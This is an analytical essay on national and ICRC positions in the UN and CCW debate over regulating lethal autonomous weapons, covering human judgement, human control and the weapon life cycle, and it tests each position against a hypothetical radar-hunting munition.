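Indian diplomats raise security concerns more gently than the think tank IDSA does. Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, asked governments to acknowledge that the treaty's parties "inhabit differing security realities". IDSA argues that India has two hostile nuclear-armed neighbours, that China is investing heavily in autonomy, and that India cannot risk a legal framework that favours countries with more advanced technology. It connects this with India's refusal to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, both of which India regards as discriminatory. These concerns seem to explain India's position better than the legal argument alone, since a government that fears a lasting technological disadvantage has an obvious reason to keep its design choices free.

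The same concern probably affects what kind of agreement India will accept, and in which forum. Ray said India could support a politically binding instrument, short of a treaty, based on the eleven Guiding Principles that the Group adopted in 2019. India also wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it can block a text. In December 2023 it was one of four states, with Belarus, Mali and Russia, to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Its support for the June 2026 exchanges is consistent with that vote, because the exchanges dealt with military AI more widely. Even there, according to NDTV, Singh warned of a "real risk of fragmentation" from parallel processes and said that smaller initiatives should reinforce the established ones.

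### The framework for trustworthy AI in defence

India does apply standards to the early stages at home. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's military research agency, has produced a framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. IDSA describes it as a risk-based model for assessing defence AI during research and development. India presented the framework at a side event in Geneva on 15 June 2026. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament, promoted it in the First Committee in October, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

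India's submission to the Secretary-General lists the framework's five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. For the radar-hunting munition, reliability would include recognising enemy radars through jamming, and security would include stopping an enemy from tampering with the signal library. Transparency would help investigators find out why the munition dived on one signal and not another. Fairness and privacy have little to do with radars but would matter a great deal for software that identifies people as suspected fighters.

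The five principles describe qualities of a system and do not include human judgement. IDSA goes further and recommends that defence planners give any Indian prototype "meaningful human-in-the-loop controls".

The framework also shows that India objects to design standards only when they are international and binding. India's working paper of May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposed that states apply any regulations nationally, in line with their own policies. It also supported a list of voluntary safeguards that includes fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, rigorous testing, and training for operators and commanders. Two months earlier, India had asked the Group to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the section on such measures, while accepting that they apply "throughout the entire life cycle".

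### Whether the parts fit together

India insists that limiting new rules to the use of weapons would not weaken existing law, which it says applies to the whole life cycle, including design and development. This position makes most sense if the legality of a design depends on its results. A state that launches a munition unable to tell a military radar from a civilian one breaks the law at launch, so it has to design the munition carefully whether or not a treaty regulates design. States could then apply human judgement wherever it does most good, and no stage would need its own international rule. The May 2025 working paper fits this reading, since India wrote there that judgement and oversight may "be implemented at various stages of the life cycle", depending on the weapon and the circumstances.

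Singh's June 2026 wording is harder to reconcile with munitions that nobody supervises in flight. "At various stages" lets a state choose where people exercise judgement, whereas "throughout" suggests that they exercise it at every stage. For these munitions, "throughout" cannot literally include the flight.

A more serious objection is that India says choices at the design and programming stages can help satisfy the requirement for human judgement, but would place no binding duties on those choices. If so, an engineer who carelessly adds a civilian radar's signal to the library has failed at part of that requirement, and it seems odd for the new rules not to cover the failure until someone launches the weapon. Responsibility is also awkward, because India's working paper places it ultimately on the human operator or user, who may have had no part in the programming. A commander would then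 answer for judgements that engineers made years earlier and that the commander may not be able to check.

India has also made the objection harder to answer. In the same week of March 2025, it said that existing law covers design and told the Group that imposing humanitarian law obligations on design "goes beyond the purview" of that law. It may have had other bodies of law in mind for the early stages, but it did not name them. The obvious candidate is the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but India is not a party to that treaty. India's submission to the Secretary-General has a similar tension. In one paragraph India supports efforts to regulate the "development, deployment and use" of military AI, and in the next it says that such efforts should concern applications and use.

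India's position is coherent on where states should accept new international obligations, but it is much weaker as an account of human judgement at every stage, because no binding rule would require that judgement at most stages.

### The munition under India's rules

Suppose the radar-hunting munition has no radio link. Engineers chose the signals it targets and programmed it to destroy itself after two hours, and planners picked the search area. On India's September 2025 reading of the compromise formula, those decisions could supply all the human judgement and control it requires. If the engineers add a link and an operator watches the flight, a human is on the loop, and under India's March 2025 definition the new rules would no longer apply, leaving only existing law. Regulating the unsupervised version more heavily makes some sense, provided that the supervision of the other version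 is real.

India's working paper might exclude both versions. It proposed regulating autonomous weapons "designed for use against humans", on the grounds that the ethical problem lies in letting machines make life-and-death decisions. A munition built to destroy radars arguably falls outside that description, although it may well kill the radar crew. India seems to have changed its position since then. According to the United Nations transcript, it said in March 2026 that the rules should include lethal autonomous weapons that can also damage or destroy objects.

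Much then depends on how strict the decisions before launch have to be. A twenty-minute flight over empty desert is much easier to judge in advance than a two-hour flight over a front full of towns. The March 2025 draft already contained limits on targets, time, area and scale. India called these "possible options amongst many others" and asked the Group to add the words "where appropriate and feasible". It also wanted the limit on targets to specify only "legitimate military objectives", which the law already requires. A government that relies entirely on decisions made before launch has more reason than most to make such limits compulsory, but India argued for loosening them.

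## States that want a treaty requiring human control

Mexico wants a treaty to ban any autonomous weapon that lacks a way to cancel an attack once someone finds it unwarranted. India could accept such a weapon if people had made the right decisions before launch, so the two governments disagree about munitions with no radio link. Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, New Zealand and Pakistan are among a loose group of states pressing for negotiations on new rules. These states broadly agree that good design and testing cannot replace control over each attack, but they disagree on what that control must include and which weapons to ban outright.

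Several of these states explained their reasoning in April 2025 submissions to the United Nations on military AI. Austria's remarks on autonomous weapons mostly restated its support for a legally binding instrument, and New Zealand referred readers to an earlier submission. Most of the detail therefore comes from Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt.

### The legal, ethical and security arguments

Pakistan made the legal argument at greatest length. It wrote that humanitarian law relies on human judgement, discretion and sensitivity to context, which AI systems cannot easily replicate. It argued that a state therefore risks violating the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions if it lets a machine select and engage targets. Mexico also argued that autonomous weapons replace an "indispensable contextual assessment". It wants people to make every decision to deploy, activate or override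 an armed system, because people can bear legal responsibility. Pakistan added that commanders might try to shift the blame for unlawful attacks onto the AI.

A treaty requiring human judgement could add to existing law even if that law already depends on such judgement, because existing law forbids certain results without specifying what a person must do to avoid them. A commander who sends the radar-hunting munition over a town for two hours can claim to have weighed the risk to civilians. No existing rule caps the flight time or requires an abort link, but a treaty could do both. The ICRC describes some of the rules it wants as additional to existing humanitarian law, which is easier to defend than a claim that the law already contains them.

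The ethical argument applies however well the weapons work. Pakistan worried that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines would leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning. El Salvador, which also wants binding rules eventually, objected to letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. The argument is much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target radars, even though an attack on a radar may kill its crew.

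Pakistan's security argument reflects its position as a nuclear-armed state with a nuclear-armed rival. It warned that autonomous weapons could entangle conventional fighting with nuclear forces. For example, the munition might destroy a radar that matches its library but that the enemy also relies on for warning of a nuclear attack. The strike might be lawful and still convince the enemy that a nuclear attack was coming. Pakistan also wrote that removing human control in a crisis could make it difficult to limit a conflict's size and duration. For instance, a munition that nobody can recall might strike half an hour after a ceasefire.

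Egypt shares the concern about escalation. It asked governments to concentrate on systems that enable the use of force or make it more likely, and on offensive capabilities more than defensive ones. It said greater autonomy in nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles creates unknown risks.

The legal, ethical and security arguments support different rules. The legal argument mainly supports limits that a commander can adjust for each attack, while the ethical argument points towards a ban on weapons that target people. The security argument is the most direct reason to keep a way to stop an attack, because political circumstances can change after launch even if nothing near the target does.

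### Why good design is not enough

These states also want strict rules for the early stages of the life cycle. Mexico wrote that risks "arise from the initial stages of design and development", and called for meaningful human control throughout the life cycle, including rigorous testing before deployment. Egypt wants all software, algorithms and designs to be explainable and to remain open to critical human revision. Austria cited the duty under Article 36 to review new weapons.

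Many of these demands resemble provisions in the text that the Group of Governmental Experts was negotiating. The July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it, included testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also required that a weapon be predictable and reliable enough in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. For the radar-hunting munition, this would mean testing it beside civilian radars and under jamming, and giving staff a signal library they can inspect and correct.

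The rules for use would limit each attack's targets, area, duration and scale, and would give people a way to intervene.

Pakistan's submission gives a good reason why the early work cannot replace such rules. A system tested in one environment, with one set of data, may not perform reliably in a different and more complicated one. Even a perfect test of how often the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a military one could not show whether an ambulance will be parked beside a particular radar on the day of an attack.

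Egypt seems to want a treaty because it distrusts governments' promises. It observed that governments say their doctrine maintains human control, but that some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous for military advantage. If so, a rule about what commanders must do each time they use a weapon would give more assurance than a state's promise about how it designs its weapons.

The group makes two claims. The first is that decisions about a weapon in general cannot replace decisions about a particular attack. India's proposal to count earlier choices comes close to denying this, although those choices include mission planning, which usually concerns a particular attack. The second claim, which is harder to defend, is that even a careful decision at launch cannot replace the ability to act afterwards. Ireland made this claim when it proposed its wording in September 2026, and Mexico's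 demand for a means of cancellation implies it.

The second claim has a military drawback. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and a munition that must stay in contact loses much of that advantage. Mexico did not say whether a link that fails under jamming would satisfy its rule. A munition could be designed to abandon its attack when it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the link.

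### The Red Cross committee's proposals

The ICRC has worked out the position in most detail, although it is a humanitarian organisation and not a government. Its August 2026 working paper defends provisions already in the draft and proposes exact wording for two additions.

Of the draft's existing provisions, the ICRC especially wanted to keep the ban on using an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It linked this ban to the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander can limit the effects of an attack only if the weapon behaves as its testers said it would. The ICRC also urged governments to preserve the detailed measures for human judgement and control, and warned them not to narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon, on which all the other provisions depend.

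The first addition would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording includes weapons "designed or used" in this way, so the ban would also apply to a weapon built to destroy vehicles but adapted to target people.

The ICRC gave three reasons. First, it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, against soldiers as well as civilians, because a soldier can cease to be a lawful target within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Second, the weapons might spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them.

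The first reason is the most persuasive, because a target profile is bad at recognising surrender, a problem that does not arise when the target is a radar. This reason is still a judgement about likely conditions, and a government could reply that some future sensor will recognise a surrender. That reply would not weaken the other two reasons, since a more capable anti-personnel weapon would be at least as attractive to a police force or a criminal gang.

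The second addition would limit all remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the Group's text, including the one from December 2025, contained this restriction, but negotiators removed it. Under the ICRC's rule, an army could still attack a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, but it could not use an autonomous weapon to find and attack one.

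The ICRC called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027, even without the additions the ICRC had proposed. This tactical choice was probably sensible, since insisting on the additions first might have lost it the existing text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots took a similar position in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), urging governments to negotiate from the text and add a ban on anti-personnel systems during the negotiations. It also complained that the Group's focus on compliance with the law risked downplaying the broader importance of human control over force.

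### Where the supporters disagree

Not all governments in this group define the weapons they want banned by their targets. Mexico's submission lists four kinds of weapon to prohibit: those that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets, those that cannot apply proportionality, those with no means of cancellation, and those that cause unnecessary suffering. This list would not rule out an anti-personnel weapon that fell outside all four categories, though Mexico might well also support the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people.

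Read literally, Mexico's proportionality item would ban every weapon that cannot itself weigh civilian harm against military advantage, including the radar-hunting munition and probably every autonomous weapon now in service. It would also imply that a machine able to do the weighing might be acceptable, which conflicts with Mexico's objection to removing human judgement. Mexico may have meant that people must be able to use the weapon proportionately. The ICRC's wording avoids the problem because its test is whether people can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

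Egypt bases its proposed prohibition on human control, but it gave two versions of the rule in consecutive sentences. Under the first, a treaty would ban weapons that both operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully. Under the second, it would ban every weapon that operates without human control. The second ban is much broader because it omits the condition about lawful use, so it would cover an uncontrolled weapon that a state could use lawfully in an empty desert.

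New Zealand's submission says that its defence force intends to pursue the opportunities AI offers. In it, New Zealand supports multilateral work on norms but does not ask for a treaty on all military AI. Austria and New Zealand also endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on responsible military AI, which is not legally binding. Mexico warned that, without clear legal rules, nobody should read the word "responsible" as tacit acceptance of autonomous military capabilities. These positions are compatible, but the states appear to differ in how much they trust voluntary commitments.

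These states differ more over decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to a person. The ICRC's August proposals concern weapons that select targets themselves, so they do not cover this software. Austria wants guardrails for it that protect "human agency", but discussed them separately from the treaty it wants on autonomous weapons. Egypt would have a new UN process on military AI prioritise target selection and command and control over logistics and intelligence. Pakistan warned that automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, could lead commanders to ignore context or their own caution. Mexico accepted that AI might make command decisions more efficient, provided they remain under significant human control.

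None of these governments proposed a specific test for whether an officer has really examined a recommendation. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons could therefore have almost no effect on an officer who approves targets every few seconds. Mexico's preferred solution is to discuss autonomous weapons and military AI together. Egypt wants a single UN track for military AI and argued that the Group of Governmental Experts cannot replace it, because the Group's membership is not universal and its mandate is too narrow. Egypt also called the Group's progress "quite minimal", though it has not given up on the Group. According to UNODA's list of documents, Egypt and Türkiye were the only governments to submit national working papers to the Group in 2026.

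Egypt and Mexico also differ on enforcement. Mexico wants a treaty with effective monitoring and accountability mechanisms. Egypt warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" and discriminatory export controls, and defended states' right to acquire AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Egypt's position here seems similar to India's, and Egypt might find it difficult to accept a monitoring system strong enough for Mexico.

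### What the support counts measure

Campaigners and diplomats often cite large numbers of supporters, but the numbers measure different things.

| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 states | Joined Brazil's statement that the Group's text was a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| August 2026 | Over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties | Had supported negotiations based on that text, alone or jointly |
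| 4 September 2026 | 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties | The same count, updated |
| 4 September 2026 | 130 states | Had at some time expressed general support for a legally binding instrument |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 states | Voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 states | Supported a legally binding instrument, by a campaign count midway through the Review Conference |

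The figures for 4 September come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation monitors government positions, and Stop Killer Robots relies on its data, so the counts come from treaty advocates. They are still informative because the organisation explains what it counted.

Brazil led the effort to get states sympathetic to a treaty to support a particular text. Its September 2025 statement became Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), submitted on behalf of 44 states, including Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Pakistan but not Egypt. An updated version in September 2026 had 47 supporters. The larger total of 76 includes states that spoke individually or through the African Group, which called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations".

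A government can accept a text as a starting point while disliking much of it. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. The count also covers several similar versions of the text, from May 2025 to the start of the Group's final session on 31 August 2026. Some governments therefore endorsed a version that still restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and it is unclear from the count how many would insist on restoring that limit.

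The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is lower than 130 probably because the campaign counted more narrowly in November, perhaps including only governments that took this position at the conference. Thirty-two governments are unlikely to have changed their minds in less than three months.

The First Committee vote on 29 October 2026 drew the largest number of states in favour, but it is the weakest evidence of support for strict rules. The result was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", a term that covers both binding and non-binding agreements. At least 33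 of the governments that voted for it were not among the 130 that had expressed general support for a binding instrument by early September. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to a ban on targeting people or to a compulsory abort link.

The vote does show movement on negotiations, since the 2026 resolution went further than the previous year's and received seven more votes in favour. The earlier resolution, sponsored by Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others, called on the CCW only to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. It passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

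Opinion is more divided among the countries that speak most often. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 most frequent speakers in the Group's March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### Negotiating without the main military powers

A treaty that the United States and Russia refuse to join would not bind two of the states most able to build these weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favour a binding agreement, while countries with the technology are reluctant.

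Stop Killer Robots answers that states which still value international law should go ahead without the others, to protect existing norms and civilians in current wars. The argument about norms is reasonable, but the one about civilians is weaker in the short term, because a treaty would not directly restrain a government that stayed out. The campaign cites the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and of military AI by the United States in Iran and by Israel in Gaza, and Russia, the United States and Israel all voted against the October resolution.

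But some states that make advanced arms also support negotiating a treaty. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden were among the 44 states behind the 2025 working paper, although supporting negotiations does not commit them to a treaty. Buyers also have influence. If many states could lawfully buy only munitions with an abort link and thorough test results, manufacturers elsewhere would have a commercial reason to provide them. The rules could also slow the spread of anti-personnel weapons to police forces and armed groups, a danger that does not come only from the largest armies.

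The objection weakens the security argument for a treaty more than the moral and legal ones, because the security argument depends much more on who joins. A government that thinks it is wrong for a machine to choose human targets, or that it cannot use such weapons lawfully, has a reason to renounce them whatever its rivals do. But Pakistan would gain little protection from accidental escalation if it accepted limits and India did not, and it might reasonably fear falling behind.

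The supporters also have to choose a forum. Brazil's joint statement called for negotiations within the CCW, where the objectors can take part but can also block agreement. Løvold points out that the convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. In October 2026 Egypt asked for negotiations to finish "within a fixed, determined timeframe", and Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. Egypt's request was one of several competing ideas for the new mandate.

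According to Stop Killer Robots, a veto cannot stop negotiations from starting, because Article 8 of the CCW lets any state propose a protocol in writing and a majority of the parties then convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The campaign puts that majority at 65, and 70 parties had supported negotiations on the Group's text by September 2026, so there might be enough support. But some of those governments may have supported negotiations only because they expected the major powers to take part, and the majority would still have to decide how the conference makes decisions.

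### The munition under these rules

India's approach could permit a version of the radar-hunting munition with no radio link and a timer that destroys it after two hours. Mexico would prohibit this version because nobody could cancel the attack. Ireland's proposed wording would apparently rule it out too, because no one could act on a changed judgement after launch. Egypt's position would depend on whether limits set before launch count as human control.

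The ICRC's proposals are less strict about the link. Neither of its two additions requires a means of recall, and the munition satisfies both because it searches for military radars and its target profile does not represent people. The result would depend on the attack. A commander could probably justify a short flight over empty desert, but a long one over towns would be much harder to defend.

All of these governments would find the munition easier to accept if it had a link to an operator who watched its flight. The ICRC, unlike India, would still apply new rules to it.

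If the air force replaced the library of radar signals with one that recognises infantry soldiers' handheld radios, the ICRC would ban this version, however good the link and however attentive the operator, because the signals represent people. Mexico's list and Egypt's formula would not clearly ban it. The draft that governments in the group accepted as a starting point does not resolve this difference, so they would have to settle it in negotiations.

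## States that say existing law is enough: the United States, Russia and Israel

The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the October 2026 resolution that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. All three hold that humanitarian law already binds whoever uses such a weapon, and none wants a treaty to add to it. They agree much less on what the people involved should do. US military policy has required human "judgment" since 2012, and American diplomats resist the word "control". Russia accepts "control" but wants each state to decide what it consists of. Israel relies mainly on the chain of command and on careful conduct by everyone in it.

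### What the American directive requires

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

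This makes human judgement a design requirement, which India wants to keep out of international rules. The directive's glossary does not define "human judgment" or explain what level is appropriate.

The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input after activation, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The radar-hunting munition is therefore autonomous, because its commander chose only a type of target. Adding an operator who could abort the attack would not change this, but under India's March 2025 definition it would exempt the munition from the new rules.

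The munition would need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to verify seven points. Among other things, the design must let people exercise appropriate judgement when the air force uses the weapon as planned, and it must account for risks to anything that is not a target. The munition must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. Lawyers must also have made a preliminary review.

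Testers then have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The munition would face decoys, jamming and attempts to tamper with the signal library. Testers also look for unanticipated behaviour and check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. Senior officials review the weapon again before it is fielded, and this time they require completed work rather than plans. The air force must have demonstrated that trained operators can understand the controls and that the training works, and lawyers must have finished their review.

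Anyone who then authorises or directs an attack must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders must also keep to the uses that officials approved. If the air force wanted the munition to target infantry radios instead of radars, it would need two new approvals because the type of target would be new. The ICRC would ban that version, while American officials would review it and might accept it. Software changes after fielding require further tests to make sure that safety features still work.

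Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

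Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply all this, or whether reviewers would accept a munition with no abort link. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons and how it reviews them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive could support either answer. It treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that others may have no supervisor, and a munition that destroys itself after two hours would probably meet the timing rule. But the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A two-hour timer would do little to stop a munition that turns towards the wrong signal after ten minutes. Because these principles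 apply to AI, the answer might also depend on whether the software that matches signals counts as AI.

### Why American officials prefer "judgment"

The directive's own vocabulary partly explains the preference. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person keeps "operator control" over the decision to select targets. In those terms, a treaty requiring human control over each target would ban autonomous weapons as a class, including the defensive ones that the Pentagon exempts from senior review. A commander can, however, exercise judgement before launch and leave target selection to the machine.

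The directive also requires reviewers to check that a weapon will act as its commander and operator intend. Manual control does not guarantee this, since a gunner who aims every shot by hand may hit the wrong building more often than a guided weapon would. That is a good reason not to treat control as sufficient, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because a text can require both control and weapons that act as intended, as the compromise formula does.

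In March 2026 the American delegation rejected "human control" in the Group's draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports this for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty. Many delegations objected that the American phrase was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

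Their objection seems right. The American phrase describes the commander's honesty and diligence but sets no condition on what the commander is able to do. A commander who studied the search area conscientiously and then launched a munition that nobody could recall would satisfy it. "Care" adds something, since a commander who ignored available information would fail to meet the standard, but the existing rule on precautions already covers much of that.

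Some delegations also opposed "human control" because the term does not appear in humanitarian law. According to Varella, Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century. Governments negotiating new rules can use new terms, but Pakistan's reply does not make "human control" any clearer.

### A policy under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the policy every year. Previously the department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive only once a decade. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

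In the memorandum, Trump ordered officials to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that military AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what Mexico and Ireland want during an attack. However, the memorandum covers AI across the national security agencies, and is also meant to stop companies from disabling or altering systems that the armed forces depend on.

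The administration had already clashed with one such company, Anthropic, whose terms prohibit the use of its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Varella, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it refused to change those terms, and OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department. Under the reported wording, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires judgement but not control over each target, so that clause may restrict very little. Its effect could also change whenever the Pentagon rewrites its policy.

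Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He feared that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and that friendly troops and civilians would die as a result. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such deaths so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. This argument for safeguards does not depend on sympathy for the UN, which may make it more persuasive in Washington. A Senate committee also approved provisions on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

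The Pentagon is trying to field these systems faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach its first operational stage by October 2027 and that its mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly and at scale. Officials trying to move quickly may well come to see two rounds of senior review as an unnecessary barrier.

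The revision weakens the American case at the UN. The directive is good evidence that a state can make detailed rules on human judgement without a treaty, but one president could order new rules within three months, and no other government had a say in the change.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has also promoted voluntary international standards. In February 2023, at the first summit on responsible military AI, the Biden administration launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomy. As Italy, Israel and Lithuania described it to the United Nations, its measures include legal reviews, rigorous testing, well-defined uses, limits on unintended bias and oversight by senior officials. It also calls for safeguards to detect and respond to unintended consequences.

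Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own AI principles, so the declaration in effect offered American standards to other armed forces. A safeguard against unintended consequences might be an abort link for the radar-hunting munition, but each government would decide that for itself.

The declaration's current standing is doubtful. Israel and Japan still described it as an active initiative in April 2025, but in February 2026 the United States declined to sign the outcome document of that year's summit on responsible AI, which 35 of the 85 governments attending signed. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study at the University of Pennsylvania, treats this as a sign of declining American interest in multilateral work. At the Review Conference in November, the American delegation again favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according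 to Jurist. The US refusal to sign a voluntary document nine months earlier weakens that argument.

### Russia: each state chooses its form of control

Russia accepts a wider range of measures as human control than the United States does, but requires fewer of them. In its April 2025 submission to the United Nations, Russia wrote that humans should have control over AI-based weapons and always remain responsible for decisions to use force. But it wanted states to choose the forms and methods of control, and said that "direct control need not be the only option".

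Russia listed eight ways to exercise control. Several match measures in the Group's draft, such as limits on targets, time, area and scale, and prompt intervention to deactivate the weapon. Others are making the weapon more reliable, testing it realistically, training its operators, and monitoring its manufacture and disposal.

A state could choose only the easiest items on the list and then describe a munition as under human control because it rarely malfunctions and its operators passed a course. This stretches the meaning of "control" too far, since reliability helps people predict what a weapon will do but does not enable them to change it. In the same submission, Russia dismissed "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as notions that generally have no legal bearing. Presumably it objects to reliability as an international standard, not as an engineering goal.

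In one stricter passage, Russia wrote that a human operator "or an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, including to deactivate the weapon. Taken alone, this seems to exclude a radar-hunting munition with no radio link. But an "upper-level control system" might itself be software, and Russia leaves the method to each state. A Russian commander could probably argue that the signal library, the search area and the two-hour timer provided enough control.

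Russia assigns responsibility more widely than India does. The official who sets the task and gives the order is responsible for the weapon's use and must know how it works. Developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions, so an engineer who carelessly added a civilian radar to the library could not shift all the blame to the commander.

Russia opposes new rules more firmly than the United States does. It saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions, and thought even non-binding norms of "responsible" use were premature. It also argued that humanity and the public conscience cannot by themselves justify banning a weapon. Jurist reported that at the November 2026 Review Conference, Russia repeated that existing law covers these technologies and raised procedural objections.

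Russia also has a practical interest in avoiding restrictions. Grantland and colleagues describe software that Russian forces use in Ukraine to extract coordinates from drone video and calculate artillery fire. The software supports human decisions and is not itself an autonomous weapon, but a broad rule on military AI could cover it.

### Israel: care and the chain of command

Israel's submission is more conciliatory. Its main requirement for human involvement is that states operate military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Here "control" means that superiors in a military organisation direct the subordinates who use the weapons, not that anyone must control a munition in flight.

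Israel wants people involved across the weapon's life cycle. It says personnel should take appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use military AI, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons. It also says states should take steps such as legal reviews. Israel wants states to apply measures for responsible development and use "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", which leaves them to decide which stages are relevant.

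Under Israel's list, engineers would check the radar-hunting munition's signal library, lawyers would review the weapon, a senior official would oversee its development and a commander would answer for the launch. Even then, the list would not rule out a version with no abort link. It helps that several people have duties before launch, but each may assume the others have checked properly, and the commander, who acts last, may know least about the software.

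Israel also wrote that it saw value in "inclusive multilateral discussions" on military AI. Eight months later it voted against holding the June 2026 exchanges, which were open to every UN member. It may have objected to the General Assembly as the forum, but nothing in its submission suggested this.

### The arguments they share

The legal argument is that humanitarian law binds people and states whatever weapon they use. A commander who attacks civilians breaks the same rule whether the weapon is a rifle or an autonomous munition. Türkiye took a similar view in September 2026, when it insisted that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. According to Jurist, the majority at the Review Conference answered that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. In March the ICRC had said that the Group's text should clarify how the law applies to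 autonomous weapons and add specific measures.

The American directive supports the majority's view that existing law is not enough. The law of war already bound American commanders in 2012, yet the Pentagon still found it necessary to write rules on testing, operator controls and senior approval. An American official could reply that such detail belongs in national policy, but national policy protects civilians only from armed forces whose governments write good policies and follow them.

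The three governments also argue that autonomy may reduce civilian harm. Trump's memorandum cites precise operations, and Israel suggests that new technology may help armed forces comply with the law. Russia argues that machines can avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Pakistan, by contrast, wants to keep people involved partly for their compassion and moral reasoning.

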